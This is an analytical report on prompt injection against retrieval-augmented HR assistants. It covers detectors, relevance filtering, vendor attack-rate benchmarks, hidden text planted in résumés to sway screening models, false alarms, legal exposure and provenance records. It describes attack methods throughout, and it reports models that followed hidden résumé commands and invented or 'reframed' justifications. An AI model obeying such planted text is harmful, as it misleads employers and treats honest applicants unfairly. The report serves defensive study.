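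The ranking would also need changes for hiring, because it gives all retrieved documents priority over the user. That may suit a collection of approved product pages, but in a recruitment system it would give Carl's résumé priority over Ben's request.

#### A small detector that reads the question too

Rai's detector, nokast-secureRAG, reads the user's question together with the retrieved text, because an order to delete all previous output is normal in a disk software manual but suspicious in a news article. The detector is a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an employer's own hardware. A larger model wrote 5,233 examples, a second large model labelled them independently, and Rai trained the detector on examples where the two agreed.

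The detector caught 99.4% of the attacks and flagged 2.6% of the harmless cases in a set of 659 held-out examples. If that rate held, a company whose staff ask 1,000 harmless questions a day would get about 26 false alarms a day. Rai also built 120 pairs in which the same sentence is harmless in one context and an attack in the other. The detector classified both uses correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for Protect AI's public detector and 17.5% for a keyword filter.

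However, the question added little on most examples. When Rai removed it, the detector still caught 98.7% of the attacks, and false alarms rose only to 3.8%. The training and test examples also came from the same generator and shared some attack templates. Rai acknowledges not testing adaptive attackers.

The detector did far worse on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG that contain false facts but no commands, flagging only two (0.7%). Before Rai's training, the same model had flagged 14.3%, so learning to recognise commands seems to have made it worse at detecting anything else. It would almost certainly pass a staff note that falsely says parental leave is ten weeks.

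#### Keeping only what is relevant

MINE doesn't look for attacks at all. It splits the retrieved text into short passages and keeps those that are close to the question and to one another, on the theory that a planted command will be about something else. For a set of passages S and a question q, it seeks the highest value of

−½ ln(1 − sim(q, S)²) − α × Var(S)

Here sim(q, S) is the cosine similarity between the question and the normalised average of the passages' vectors. Var(S) measures how widely the passages spread around that average, and α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, determines how much the spread counts. Their program finds an approximate solution, because checking every possible set would take too long.

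They tested the method on questions about short and long documents and on a tool-use benchmark. The long documents averaged 4,032 words, closer to the length of a benefits guide than to the usual test passage of a few hundred words. Across three open models, the average success rate of the five known attacks was about 0.5% on short documents and at most 1.6% on long ones. The method barely changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on clean documents.

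The team then wrote an attack with full knowledge of MINE. It plants two passages on the document's own topic, one at each end of the text. The table shows results on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Defence | Attack success, short | Correct answers, short | Attack success, long | Correct answers, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 13.7% | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 16.3% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 58.5% |
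| Trained detector (INDIRECT-PIA) | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 23.2% |
| MINE | 4.8% | 85.5% | 23.2% | 65.1% |

The detector stopped every attack but removed so much genuine text that it was almost useless. MINE had the best balance, although nearly a quarter of the attacks on long documents succeeded. Phan and colleagues overstate how adaptive this attacker is when they call it fully adaptive, because they designed one strategy by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues improved their attacks over many rounds.

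MINE has a more basic limit. It would drop an off-topic command in a résumé, but for Ana's question it would rank the false leave figure first. The spread is zero for a set with one passage, so the formula gives 1.27 for the false staff note, 0.51 for the handbook page and 0 for Carl's résumé. Phan and colleagues distinguish injected commands from false information and built their method for commands. A relevance filter may also do little when Ben asks for a summary of one file, since almost any sentence in it could be relevant.

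### What developers report for their models

Model developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes an excerpt that compares models on an indirect-attack benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

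| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. An outside firm runs the benchmark, but the comparison comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. On a different benchmark, LivePI, rates in May 2026 ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*.

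OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a large improvement, with the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rising from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses as the model trains. This partly answers Nasr and colleagues' criticism of training on a fixed collection of attacks. But OpenAI's internal test also uses GPT-Red, so the result may be a weaker guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

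The two companies ran different tests, so the small gap between 0.2% and 0.21% doesn't show which model is safer. OpenAI had earlier tested attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between an assistant and a user's other services. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that connectors were the only attack surface tested in the GPT-5.5 card, and only with known attacks. OpenAI dropped the test for Astra because recent models score close to the maximum.

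Results also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks well but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

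In browser tests, prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. These tests didn't measure how often a prompt injection in a résumé influences a hiring assistant, so an employer can't use the results as the error rate of its own system.

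They also mostly concern commands. In Li's trials, assistants often adopted false readings from documents that contained no commands. A model that is very good at refusing commands in a file can therefore still accept false information from it.

### A low rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

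P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for Opus 4.5 from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that can be used to check this.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
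| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure every time, most clearly at 100 attempts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt rate averages over all of them, but an attacker who keeps trying in a very hard scenario may never succeed.

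If all 300 applicants for a job plant text, and each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. If only three applicants plant text, it is 0.6%. The number of people who try matters as much as the success rate per attempt. Applicants might copy the same trick from the same website, and their attempts would then tend to succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes among 300 attempts is 0.6 either way. The rate for ordinary applicants could be well below the rate for a benchmark's expert attacks.

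### Whether the problem can be fixed

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argued that the familiar comparison with SQL injection gives developers false hope. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it may never have an equivalent of the parameterised query. His example is a recruitment system that receives a CV containing a hidden order to approve the candidate.

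He thinks marking, training and detection are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. They are still worth using because they make attacks harder, but he warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to limit the damage with ordinary software controls on what the system can do. He also recommends detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may show up there.

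The developers point to falling attack success rates and to the effect of combining defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who said that a well-trained model, injection probes and the Auto Mode of the coding tool Claude Code together bring the success rate to "~0". Opus 5 resisted injection better than Opus 4.8 on the published tests, and an imperfect defence can still deter an applicant who has one chance and no feedback.

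The two sides disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes, and David C accepts that defences can reduce the risk. They differ on what an attack success rate near zero allows an employer to do. A parameterised query works however the attacker phrases the input, while "~0" covers only the attacks tried so far on a particular product. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero in one setting and did badly in another.

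David C advises buyers to ask whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains. An assistant that answers leave questions from pages only HR can edit probably can, since few people could plant malicious instructions and Ana can check its answers against the handbook. An assistant that reads 300 résumés and can also open the pay-band sheet and send email can tolerate less, because one successful injection could expose everyone's salary.

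## 2025 to 2026: measuring résumés written to sway the screening model

The risk from 300 résumés depends on how many applicants plant text in them and how often it works. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the first large count of these attempts. They searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the research, and flagged about 1% for deliberately hidden text. Such field evidence from hiring software is rare, but the count doesn't show how often the attempts worked.

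### One résumé in a hundred

The résumés came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs and from applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and sort applications.

| Source | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Share flagged | Data injections among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching product | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 | 1.19% | 90.5% |
| Applicant tracking systems | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 | 0.91% | 95.7% |

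Most of the hidden text listed skills. Some applicants hid work experience, a certificate, or requirements copied from the job advert. Based on the shares in the table, only about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained a command, or roughly one in 1,400 of all those studied. All of these commands were in readable language rather than the machine-tuned strings that feature in much academic work on prompt injection.

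Applicants were hiding keywords before employers used language models for screening. In the tracking systems, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when the likely target was keyword search. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching product also fell, from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

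*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's announcement of the study, gives a more alarming picture by reporting a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. That figure appears to refer to the estimated monthly count of résumés with hidden text in the matching product. If the count rose sevenfold while the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, total résumés must have grown about tenfold (7 × 1.5 ÷ 1.0 = 10.5). hireEZ had many more files to check, but a typical applicant was no more likely to hide text. The announcement also describes the 1% as containing hidden instructions, although over 90% of the flagged résumés had none.

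The researchers had no record of who got an interview, and for ethical reasons they didn't test the planted text on live hiring systems. According to Kingery, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

### Two detectors for hidden text

The count relies on a program called the Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD). In its first stage, ordinary software examines each piece of text in the PDF and flags it if any of these is true:

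- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The text colour is very close to the background colour.
- The area around the text has almost uniform brightness when the software draws the page.
- Less than 1.5% of the pixels in that area differ from the background.

For the second test, the software treats each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and measures the distance between the text colour and the background:

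distance = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

It flags text that scores below 15. White text on white scores 0, and pale grey (250, 250, 250) on white scores 8.7. Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) on white scores 220 and passes.

In the second stage, a language model classifies each flagged excerpt as either an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark. Only about 2% of résumés reach this stage, which keeps the cost down. Because the model processes the planted text, a command in that text could in principle target the detector itself.

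The other program, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA), converts each page to an image and gives a vision model the images and the extracted text. The model looks for words that are in the text but not in the images, so it can catch hiding tricks that no rule covers. But it sometimes reports visible text as hidden, and many very long résumés exceeded the time limit.

| Detector | Precision | Average time per résumé | Average cost per résumé | Estimated cost for 200,000 résumés |
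|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCD | 86.1% | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 | $20 |
| VDA | 92.7% | 24.82 seconds | $0.0134 | $2,680 |

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that contain deliberate hidden text. The researchers estimated it by running both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checking samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
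| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

HCD flagged 793 résumés. If the samples are typical, 517 + 0.60 × 276 ≈ 683 of those flags were correct, which gives the 86.1%. The false alarms included decorative text, watermark fragments, and unusual headers and footers.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because HCD misses some hidden text. But the count also includes false alarms, which would make up about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés at 86.1% precision. HCD flagged 1.28% of the 62,029 résumés. Correcting that figure for precision and adding the 41 cases that only VDA caught gives about 724 real cases, or 1.17%.

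The hand check of unflagged résumés is too small to show how many both detectors missed. It found none in a sample of 100, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 missed résumés. That is more than twice as many as the detectors found, though the real figure is probably much lower.

### Why a rare attack is hard to detect

The researchers also tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 (1%) contained hidden text. A detector's precision depends on how common the attack is. If b is the share of files with planted text, r is the share of those that the detector catches (its recall), and f is the share of honest files that it flags by mistake, then

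precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is 1%, honest files outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small f produces many false alarms.

DataSentinel had a recall of 87% and a precision of 0.9%. It caught 87 of the 100 résumés with hidden text, but it flagged about 9,670 of the 10,000 files to do so (87 ÷ 0.009). About 9,580 of the flagged files had no hidden text. DataSentinel thus flagged about 97% of the résumés without hidden text and 87% of those with it, so an employer would have done slightly better by picking files at random.

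| Detector | Precision | Recall | Files flagged | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (the method) | 58.3% | 7% | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 45.5% | 5% | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 0.9% | 87% | about 9,670 | 87 | about 9,580 |

The last three columns follow from the published precision and recall. The PromptArmor in the table is an academic method that asks a reasoning model whether a text contains an injection, not the security firm of the same name that found the Notion résumé leak.

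PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed nearly everything because they look for commands, and a hidden list of skills reads like any other list. In Rai's tests, PromptGuard instead flagged most of the harmless passages. A detector's error rate on one kind of document is evidently a poor guide to its error rate on another.

The comparison can't rank these detectors against HCD and VDA, because the 100 positive examples were résumés that both HCD and VDA had already flagged. The separate hand check gives a better idea of HCD's performance. For a vacancy with 300 applicants, HCD would flag about four, with roughly one false alarm for every two vacancies. DataSentinel would flag about 290 of the 300.

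### Why other counts run from 1% to 41%

Before this study, the usual estimates came from a hiring platform and a staffing firm. Both are reported in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a republished New York Times article. The hiring platform Greenhouse, which processes about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of résumés in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup said it detected hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI.

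ManpowerGroup's 10% covers only résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, its head of AI solutions, Max Leaming, told Dodds (2025) in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*. Across all résumés, he guessed a "single digit percentage". The company may also count hidden text that HCD would dismiss as accidental, but this could explain only part of the gap, because HCD's first stage flags only about 2%, even before the model removes the accidents.

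Surveys give much higher numbers. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US job seekers said they had used prompt injection, and 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught an applicant doing it.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés that HCD flagged | About 1% |
| Greenhouse's own estimate | Résumés with a trick | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | AI-scanned résumés with hidden text | About 10% |
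| Greenhouse survey | Job seekers who say they have ever done it | 41% |
| Greenhouse survey | Hiring managers who say they have caught it | 22% |

The survey figures are percentages of people, and one person may send dozens of résumés. If 41% of job seekers each planted text in one application out of 41, the share of résumés with planted text would be 1%. People who adopt the trick probably use it more often than that, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary keyword tailoring. The managers' 22% is easier to reconcile with a low rate. If 1% of résumés contained planted text, a manager who carefully checked 25 résumés would have a 22% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵).

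Greenhouse sells hiring software and ManpowerGroup promotes its own screening, so both benefit from public concern about the problem. Greenhouse's 1% agrees with the hireEZ count, so a figure near 1% is the most credible for résumés in general.

### Whether planted text improves a ranking

#### Ten candidates for one job

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added to a résumé either a sentence that praised the candidate without adding a qualification or one that ordered the model to rank the candidate first. They ran 100 trials of each test with a single planted sentence.

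In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, half had five years and half had ten. The table gives the average number of places the résumé gained and, in brackets, how often it moved up.

| Who planted the text | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| One of ten equal candidates | Command | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
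| A more experienced candidate | Praise | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
| A more experienced candidate | Command | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| A less experienced candidate | Praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| A less experienced candidate | Command | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally overtake stronger ones, but with DeepSeek and the command this happens more than occasionally. The worst average rank that five candidates out of ten can have is 8 (the average of 6 to 10), so a gain of 6.5 places puts the less experienced candidate at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

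The benefit shrank as more candidates planted text and almost vanished once about eight in ten did. Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose N candidates are equal and k of them plant text that always works. They take the top k places, so their average rank improves from (N + 1)/2 to (k + 1)/2, and the average gain is

(N − k) / 2

With ten candidates, the maximum average gain is 4.5 places when one person plants text, 2.5 when five do, and 0 when all ten do. DeepSeek's 4.2 for a single candidate was close to that maximum. Because the maximum falls as more candidates plant text, a smaller gain doesn't mean the model has become better at resisting it. If nine candidates plant text that works, the honest tenth comes last, but the study didn't measure what happened to honest candidates.

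If about 1% of applicants hide text, a vacancy with 300 applicants has about three who do, and each gains most when so few do it. However, the experiment covered one job, ten résumés at a time and two inexpensive models, and it used years of experience as the only measure of quality. Real applicants differ in many more ways, and employers can now choose newer models.

#### Ratings for 150 pairs of jobs and candidates

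In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had each model rate 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then planted text in one of four places and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose. They tried four kinds of text: a command, job keywords, an invented job, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The false notice also included some commands.

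| Model setting | Command | Keywords | Invented job | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

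Leaving aside the two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning, hidden keywords were usually the weakest attack, with success rates between about 7% and 23% across all the models tested. Yet real applicants hide skills lists more than anything else. They may be trying to get past older keyword filters, or following old advice.

Mu, Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training could explain the very high rates for GPT-5. This explanation doesn't fit their results well, because GPT-5 mini with high reasoning was among the more resistant settings. The amount of reasoning seems to matter more than the approach to safety training.

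Two features of the test make the exact rates uncertain. The models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, so a rating could rise from one run to the next without any attack. The planted text also reached the model inside web-page formatting code, and some of it was labeled as hidden. Text extracted from a PDF would normally have neither the code nor the labels.

#### One unqualified candidate, two kinds of model

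More reasoning isn't always an advantage. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave three synthetic CVs for a data-science job to two versions of the open model Qwen 3 30B, one of which writes out its reasoning before answering. Both versions recommended the candidate with a relevant doctorate when the CVs contained no planted text, but switched to a business graduate who had worked as a supermarket cashier when his CV contained a hidden command.

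The standard version's justification for this was Python experience that his CV didn't contain, which Ben could catch by checking. The reasoning version's justification was instead that as a native German speaker he would fit into the Mannheim office best, which is much harder to refute. When Wirth used a more convoluted command, the reasoning version's output revealed the manipulation by stating that it had "reframed" a weakness as a strength. The study is a qualitative demonstration on one family of models and gives no success rates, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning lowers the number of successful attacks.

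#### Results from real job searches

Evidence from real applications is anecdotal. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 more that contained hidden prompts. The Star reports that a consultant got five interview invitations within days of adding hidden instructions, but that at least one recruiter found them and rejected the consultant. Neither applicant could know whether a model had followed the hidden text or even processed it, and people whose trick failed have less reason to talk to a reporter.

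Recruiters are sceptical that prompts in résumés work. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been fair two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim", and the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto couldn't think of a legitimate tracking system that such a prompt would sway. But both are describing systems they know, and ManpowerGroup has admitted that some prompts get through. Fortune (2024) quotes another ManpowerGroup executive as saying that the older white-text keyword trick works but might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. He gave no data for that estimate in the article.

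### False alarms and honest applicants

Defending against planted text can deny a fair hearing to more applicants than the planted text does. Mu, Liu and colleagues tested two defences. One was a line in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. The other, FIDS, was extra training on general texts with stray instructions inserted, so that the model learns to point them out. They also measured how many candidates the model still accepted when no résumé contained planted text.

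| Defence | Success rate of false requirements | Honest candidates rated a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Line in the prompt | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The line in the prompt made almost no difference to the strongest attack, but it stopped the model from rating many honest candidates a match. With 300 honest applicants, the number rated a match would fall from about 139 to 80 under both defences. An employer would lose 59 candidates in order to stop perhaps one or two of the three who planted text. Some of the 59 may have been poor candidates whom the undefended model rated too generously, but the test did not distinguish them from the good ones.

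Hidden text also doesn't prove that an applicant was dishonest. Tianlong Chen, who co-wrote the hireEZ study, points out in the Duke announcement that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it. Leaming notes that a recruiter or a résumé-sending service might add the text, since recruiters earn money when a candidate is hired. The applicant may also have the skills that the hidden text lists.

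Recruiters differ on what to do when they find hidden text in a résumé. One told the New York Times that she finds it almost every week and rejects those candidates. Another phoned the applicant, who apologised and laughed about it. College Recruiter's advice article *The new arms race* recommends sending flagged résumés to a person rather than rejecting them automatically, because false positives happen. That seems right for a detector like HCD, since about one in seven of its flags is wrong.

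Rejecting every flagged applicant would also affect groups unevenly. In the matching product, HCD flagged 1.29% of applicants in Asia and 1.01% of those in North America, and 1.26% of applicants with master's degrees and 1.07% of those with bachelor's degrees. These gaps are small and may have innocent causes, and Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use them to judge individuals.

Several sources recommend converting résumés to plain text before screening. This lets a recruiter see hidden words, but it also passes them to the model unless the software removes them first. OWASP's advice to ignore formatting has the same drawback. Mu, Liu and colleagues advise keeping the original file as well, which lets someone check the decision later.

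### What human review can and can't settle

Ben can catch an invented qualification if he reads the résumé itself. If he reads only the assistant's summary, a plausible argument about "fit" may well persuade him. Even a careful reader has no firm standard to compare the model with. Mu, Liu and colleagues asked three people with experience of hiring for software and machine-learning jobs to rate 61 pairs of jobs and candidates, and all three gave the same rating for only 20. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was

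κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = 0.12

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by luck. A value of 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement.

The models disagreed even more, with a κ of 0.08 for three of them on 463 pairs. One rated 80% of candidates a potential or strong match, while another gave those ratings to 20%. For an honest applicant, the employer's choice of model could easily matter more than whether a rival has hidden text in a résumé.

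People did agree on the clearly unsuitable candidates, and review helps most with these. All three people rejected 19 of the 61 pairs. Without planted text, the models also rejected 94.7% of those pairs, but attacks raised the rating in 42.2% of cases. A person who looked at the original résumés of the shortlisted candidates would probably notice most of the unsuitable ones. Reviewing the shortlist doesn't help an honest applicant who lost a place on it, so College Recruiter also suggests sampling résumés just below the cut-off.

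### Employers' legal exposure

Employment lawyers have begun to warn clients about résumés written to sway screening models, mostly without cases to cite. *AI Prompt Injections*, from the US law firm Mintz, discusses a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition to instruct the court's AI system not to challenge it. Neither Mintz nor Ohio Employer Law Blog reports a lawsuit against an employer whose screening tool followed instructions in a résumé.

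A legal claim is more likely to arise from the screening decision itself. A rejected applicant might argue that the tool discriminated or that a faulty detector wrongly flagged them as cheating, and College Recruiter notes that courts have allowed lawsuits over AI screening to proceed. Mintz advises employers to test their tools regularly for biased or manipulated results and to keep records in case someone challenges a decision. It also recommends asking vendors how they detect hidden text and what bias audits they do. Mintz considers meaningful human review the most important safeguard.

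The lawyers' warnings about other HR files are hypothetical. Ohio Employer Law Blog describes two scenarios, the tampered investigation document mentioned earlier and a complaint in which an employee plants text so that an AI tool calls the allegations credible, but it cites no real instance of either. The stakes could be higher than in hiring, because a single summary might influence whether somebody loses their job. Manipulation could also be harder to notice, because there is no pool of 300 other files to compare the result with.

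The blog recommends that employers never let AI judge credibility or discipline staff on its own. If they find planted text, they should stop the process, preserve the file and the logs, and work out what the tool read, disclosed or changed. They would still have to investigate the complaint, because hidden text in the file doesn't show that the allegations are false.

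## 2025 to 2026: recording where a document came from and who approved it

Employers can control which documents an assistant treats as company policy if its software has a provenance record for each one, showing who wrote it, who changed or approved it, and how it reached the knowledge base. The software can then keep a false staff note out of the prompt without having to recognise that the note is false. This works only as well as the approval process, and it does little for résumés, because employers can't control what applicants write in them.

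### What a provenance record holds

Suppose the handbook has a page on pay dates, and a colleague has added a line about pay dates to the staff note. Their records might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Handbook page on pay dates | Staff note |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Ben | An employee in sales |
| Uploader | Ben | The same employee |
| Source system | HR document site | Shared staff folder |
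| Content hash | 9f2c… | 41ab… |
| Version | 7 | 23 |
| Approver | Head of HR, 5 January 2026 | None |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2026 | None |

A content hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so comparing hashes shows whether the file has changed since someone approved it.

The record describes a whole file, but the assistant retrieves chunks, so the software must attach the file's identifier and version to every chunk when it splits the handbook page. It also needs a hash for each chunk, because the hash of the whole file can't verify a part of it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends preserving provenance at every step from ingestion to the final answer, and notes that current vector databases often hold little information about trust.

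Some systems also add model-written summaries of the documents to the index. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026), a paper on attacks against such indexes, proposes recording which passages each summary came from. If a summary combines the handbook page with the staff note, the cautious choice is to treat the summary as unapproved.

### What a digital signature proves

To sign the handbook page, HR's software computes a hash of the page and its record, then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly that text. It doesn't prove that the text is true or harmless, or that the signer had authority over the subject, so the company also needs a list of whose signatures count for which topics.

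In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) study signed document packages for offline assistants. In their earlier tests, a poisoned package with a valid signature passed every check. The packages can also include precomputed vectors, and the signature doesn't show that these match the text. A dishonest publisher could give a harmless passage a vector that puts it at the top of the results for a chosen question.

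The recipient can recompute the vectors to check them, but different computers give slightly different results, so the check has to allow small differences. Even when the check required a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, an attacker could displace the correct top passage for 25% of questions with one embedding model and 17% with another. An employer can avoid the problem by computing all the vectors itself from the approved text.

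### The official guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice on provenance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend using authoritative sources and logging the path that data takes through an AI system. The log should be a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations, so that no one person can change the data undetected. The agencies also recommend using hashes to detect tampering and having whoever revises the data sign the revision.

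The advice on signatures is specifically about data used to train and tune models, but signing handbook pages is a reasonable extension of it. The advice on provenance also covers data used to operate models, so it applies more directly to a knowledge base. The agencies acknowledge that provenance data alone can't show whether content is true.

OWASP recommends regular integrity audits of the knowledge base, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that it doesn't specify how to tie stored vectors to their text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined, including Amazon Web Services and Google, provides cryptographic provenance (signed records of origin) for the document collections that assistants search.

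### Ana's pay-date question

In December 2026, Ana asks when she will get paid this month. The handbook page gives pay day as the 25th, or the last working day before it if that is a holiday. The staff note contains her question almost word for word and gives the 31st. In an ordinary search, the note would probably rank first.

Suppose the company instead divides its files into three stores.

| Store | Who can add a file | What the assistant uses it for |
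|---|---|---|
| Approved policy | HR, after approval | Questions about pay, leave and benefits |
| Working documents | Any employee | Finding notes and drafts, with a warning that nobody has approved them |
| Outside uploads | Applicants and vendors | Tasks that concern the uploaded file |

A new handbook page waits outside the index until an approver has checked it. When Ana asks about pay, the software searches only the approved store. A chunk d can enter the prompt for user u at time t if

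permitted(u, d) and approved(d) and hash(d) = recorded hash(d) and t ≤ expiry(d)

The first condition is the ordinary permission filter, which both chunks pass. The staff note fails the second condition because it has no approver. A line in the note claiming HR's approval would make no difference, because the software checks the record, not the note's text. The handbook page meets all four conditions, and since the 25th is Christmas Day, the assistant tells Ana that pay day is the 24th.

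The software must classify Ana's question as one about policy. If it searches the working documents instead, it will return the false date. It is safer to search the approved store by default and use the notes only when Ana asks for them. If the approved store has no answer, the assistant should refer her to HR instead of searching the notes.

Ana should see the page's title, version and approval date below the answer. Ordinary software should add this line from the record. *Beyond Training* points out that citations in current products are text the model generates. In the ConfusedPilot demonstration, planted text got Copilot to leave out its source link, but planted text can't remove a source line that the model doesn't write.

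### Withdrawing a file

When HR withdraws a page, the software must delete every chunk with that file's identifier, along with any summaries and stored answers that used them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on layered defences, notes that a poisoned answer in a cache outlives the document it came from. The software can find such answers only if the cache records which chunks each one used.

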